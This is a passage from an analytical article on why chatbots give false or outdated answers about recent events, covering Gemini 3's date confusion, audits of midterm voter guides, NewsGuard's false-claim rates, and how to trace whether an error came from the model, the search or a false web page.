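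Both answers denied the capture and suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation. The problem may have lasted beyond the first day. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, posted on the blog In That Howling Infinite in April 2026, contains a long conversation in which ChatGPT still disputed the capture. This is one user's account, and it is unclear whether search was on.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

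The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model insisted that the year was 2024. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that when Karpathy offered evidence that the date was 17 November 2025, the model accused him of tricking it with fake images and search results. Its pre-training data ended in 2024, and its search tool was off. The model accepted the date once Karpathy switched the tool on.

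This case is better evidence about the role of search than the Maduro case, because Karpathy changed the search setting himself and the answer changed with it. ChatGPT apparently lacked the news about Maduro, but Gemini 3 rejected the correct date even though it was in the conversation. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, most of the larger models named whatever year the prompt stated, but those prompts only supplied a year, while Karpathy was disputing one the model had already given.

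A model without search has some reason to doubt screenshots, since people sometimes send fake ones. But 2024 was a poor guess for the current year, because a model's cutoff is usually months old by the time anyone uses it.

Users of Google's developer forum describe the same pattern with other versions. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the consumer app but kept giving the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, a site for developers. Another user explains that the consumer app has tools for looking up the date. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user was converting a website with Google's coding tool when the model offered to add references about a recent war. Every link was dead, and the model's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. Google's chat app gave the same user several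 good, current links. The model versions may have differed between products, so these reports don't show whether the tools made the difference.

### Voter guides for the 2026 midterms

Several organisations tested large numbers of chatbot answers before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The *Washington Post* reviewed about 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri resident included a race for a Senate seat that was not up for election. A guide for Wyoming presented candidates in municipal elections as candidates for federal office.

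The knowledge cutoff can't fully explain the Missouri race in the guide, although the race looks like an invented post-cutoff event. US senators serve six-year terms on a fixed rotation, so the model could have learned from text written years earlier that, barring a vacancy, neither Missouri seat was due for election in 2026.

Wilkins also reports that the false information in the guides usually came from AI-generated websites. If so, the chatbot repeated most of these errors from the web rather than producing them from memory. A language model may still have invented the claims earlier, when someone used it to write the websites.

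The audit's most quoted figure needs care too. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. The share of all requests that produced a wrong district was therefore

0.52 × 0.22 ≈ 11%,

and about 41% produced the right one. The article's subheading describes the 48% as an error rate. If the chatbots told users that they couldn't find the district, those answers were closer to abstentions.

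In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, counted outdated answers separately from other errors. It collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026, with web search enabled. For each of ten states, it asked 15 ordinary questions about voting and five built around false or disputed claims, in English and in Spanish. Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with a reference compiled from official sources.

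| Answers to ordinary questions in English | Share |
|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% |
| Correct at the core but incomplete or unclear | 16% |
| Outdated | 6% |
| Inaccurate in some other way | 6% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers to 20% of the English questions, or about 30. That was more than half of the six models' outdated answers, so access to search helped some models much more than others.

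The "inaccurate" category is the closest to confabulation because it includes invented requirements, deadlines, documents and contacts, but it also includes ordinary mistakes, such as presenting a conditional outcome as automatic. Inaccurate answers can be hard to distinguish from outdated ones. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, which was a day late. Election Day in 2025 fell on 4 November, so the model may have combined the 2025 date with the year 2026.

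In Spanish, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%, although the facts were the same. These rates don't represent all election questions, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and disputes. They asked each question once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps voters use.

The choice of questions and grading rules can greatly change the result. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots. All three audits came before the vote and cover candidates, procedures and districts, so they can't show whether chatbots invented winners afterwards.

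### Chatbots that stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tracked how chatbots respond to false claims in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that in August 2024, ten leading chatbots gave no real answer to 31% of NewsGuard's prompts and repeated the false claim in 18%. A year later, they answered every prompt and repeated the false claim in 35%. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. The chatbots now search the web instead of citing a data cutoff or declining to comment, and they sometimes treat unreliable sites as credible.

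NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) makes that explanation less convincing. The last row of the table and the August figures for refuted claims are calculated from the published rates.

| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no real answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Refuted the false claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |
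| False share of the answers given | 26% | 21% | 35% |

By July 2025 the chatbots had almost stopped declining to answer, yet a smaller share of their answers was false than in August 2024. The jump in false answers came in a single month, during which non-responses fell by only five points, so a change in the claims tested is a likelier cause than the fall in non-responses. According to NewsGuard's description of its method, *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round uses only ten false claims. Analysts present every claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. With only ten claims, a few difficult ones can change the average considerably. In January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

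Whether the chatbots got worse between the two Augusts also depends on how one counts non-responses. NewsGuard (2025) reported in a press release headline that the average fail rate doubled. The release also gives a broader fail rate, which counts declining to answer as a failure, and that rate fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots refuted more false claims than before but also repeated more of them. The increase in repeated claims probably matters more for a reader who would have treated "I can't answer that" as a reason to look elsewhere.

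These figures don't measure how often chatbots confabulate, because the prompts contain false claims that other people invented, and a third of the prompts are deliberately hostile. Some of the 2024 non-responses may also have reflected caution about sensitive subjects rather than a lack of knowledge. The age of a claim may also matter. In the voting study, de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about well-known election controversies, and no model affirmed the false claim more than 4% of the time. Fact-checkers had been writing about many of those claims for years, while NewsGuard tests claims that are still spreading.

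Publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false stories circulating online. The models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published articles on the subject.

### Finding the source of an error when search is on

When a chatbot without search gives a false answer, the error must come from the model or the prompt. If the chatbot can search, the error can arise at several points, and a reader who sees only the answer often can't tell which. The best place to start looking for the error is in the sources the chatbot cites.

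| What went wrong | What a check of the answer shows | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't search | There are no sources, and the facts stop around the cutoff. Asking the chatbot to search corrects the answer. | ChatGPT on Maduro |
| The search found nothing useful | The sources are real, but they are older than the event or about something else. | Perplexity on Maduro |
| The model took a preview for a report | A source dates from before the event, and its prediction matches the "result". | The Super Bowl scores, though no matching preview is known |
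| The model repeated a false page | A source makes the same false claim. | The voter guides |

Chatbots often skip a search for the same reason they fail to abstain. CJR explains that searches cost money and slow down the reply, so chatbots don't run one for every question. An automatic system decides from the wording and context whether to search, and companies don't disclose how it works. If nothing in the question suggests a recent event, the system may skip the search and leave the model to answer from its training data.

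Previews are a particular problem for scheduled events. On the morning of a final, the web has hundreds of pages about it and none with the result. A model that searches then finds names, statistics and predicted scores, all published before the game. If it gives a score based on these pages, their publication dates are the best sign of the error, because a page from before kick-off can't support any claim about the score.

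A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a web page is not confabulating, because it has a source. In a clear example from March 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told users that Google had shut down its Bard chatbot (Willison, 2023). Bing cited a news article about a tweet, in which a user had asked Bard when it would shut down and Bard had replied that it already had. Bard's source was a joke in an online comment. Someone had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. The citation made Bing's answer look well supported, and readers could find out that it was false only by tracing the sources back to the joke.

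Neither the presence nor the absence of citations proves whether a chatbot searched. A product may search without displaying its sources, and a chatbot can invent links, as the coding tool that added dead links to a user's website apparently did. The most reliable evidence is the software's own log, which ordinary users can't usually see. De la Fuente and colleagues recorded whether each answer involved a search for five of their six models. Users can run a rougher check by asking the question again with search explicitly on and then off, as Karpathy in effect did.

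### Public failures and high abstention rates

The public cases seem to conflict with the benchmark results. In LLMLagBench, which tested models without search, the best models abstained on nearly all questions about events after their cutoffs. Yet people keep finding chatbots that report games that never happened or deny that an invasion took place.

The number of users explains much of the conflict between these reports and the benchmark results. GPT-4o gave a wholly wrong answer to about 1% of the later questions. At that rate, a million such questions would produce about 10,000 false answers. People post the strange ones and rarely post "I don't know", so screenshots of false answers would keep appearing even if a model were very cautious. The Super Bowl chatbots were also older than most of the models in the benchmark, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

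The questions also differ. LLMLagBench asked for a missing fact and invited abstention. Barrett's question presented a surprising event as real, and the event seemed to contradict the model's older knowledge that Maduro was president, which made it easy for the model to deny the event. HALLMARK found the same kind of error when models judged unfamiliar new papers to be fake. A model could abstain on nearly every open question about recent events and still deny many of the events that users mention.

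Training a chatbot to rely on search for recent news may also make it less likely to decline to answer, which would do harm whenever the search fails. NewsGuard's fall in non-responses from 31% to zero is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because the models changed over that year along with their tools. A direct test would give one model the same post-cutoff questions with no search tool, with a working one, and with one that returns only pages from before the event, as a search on the morning of a Super Bowl would.
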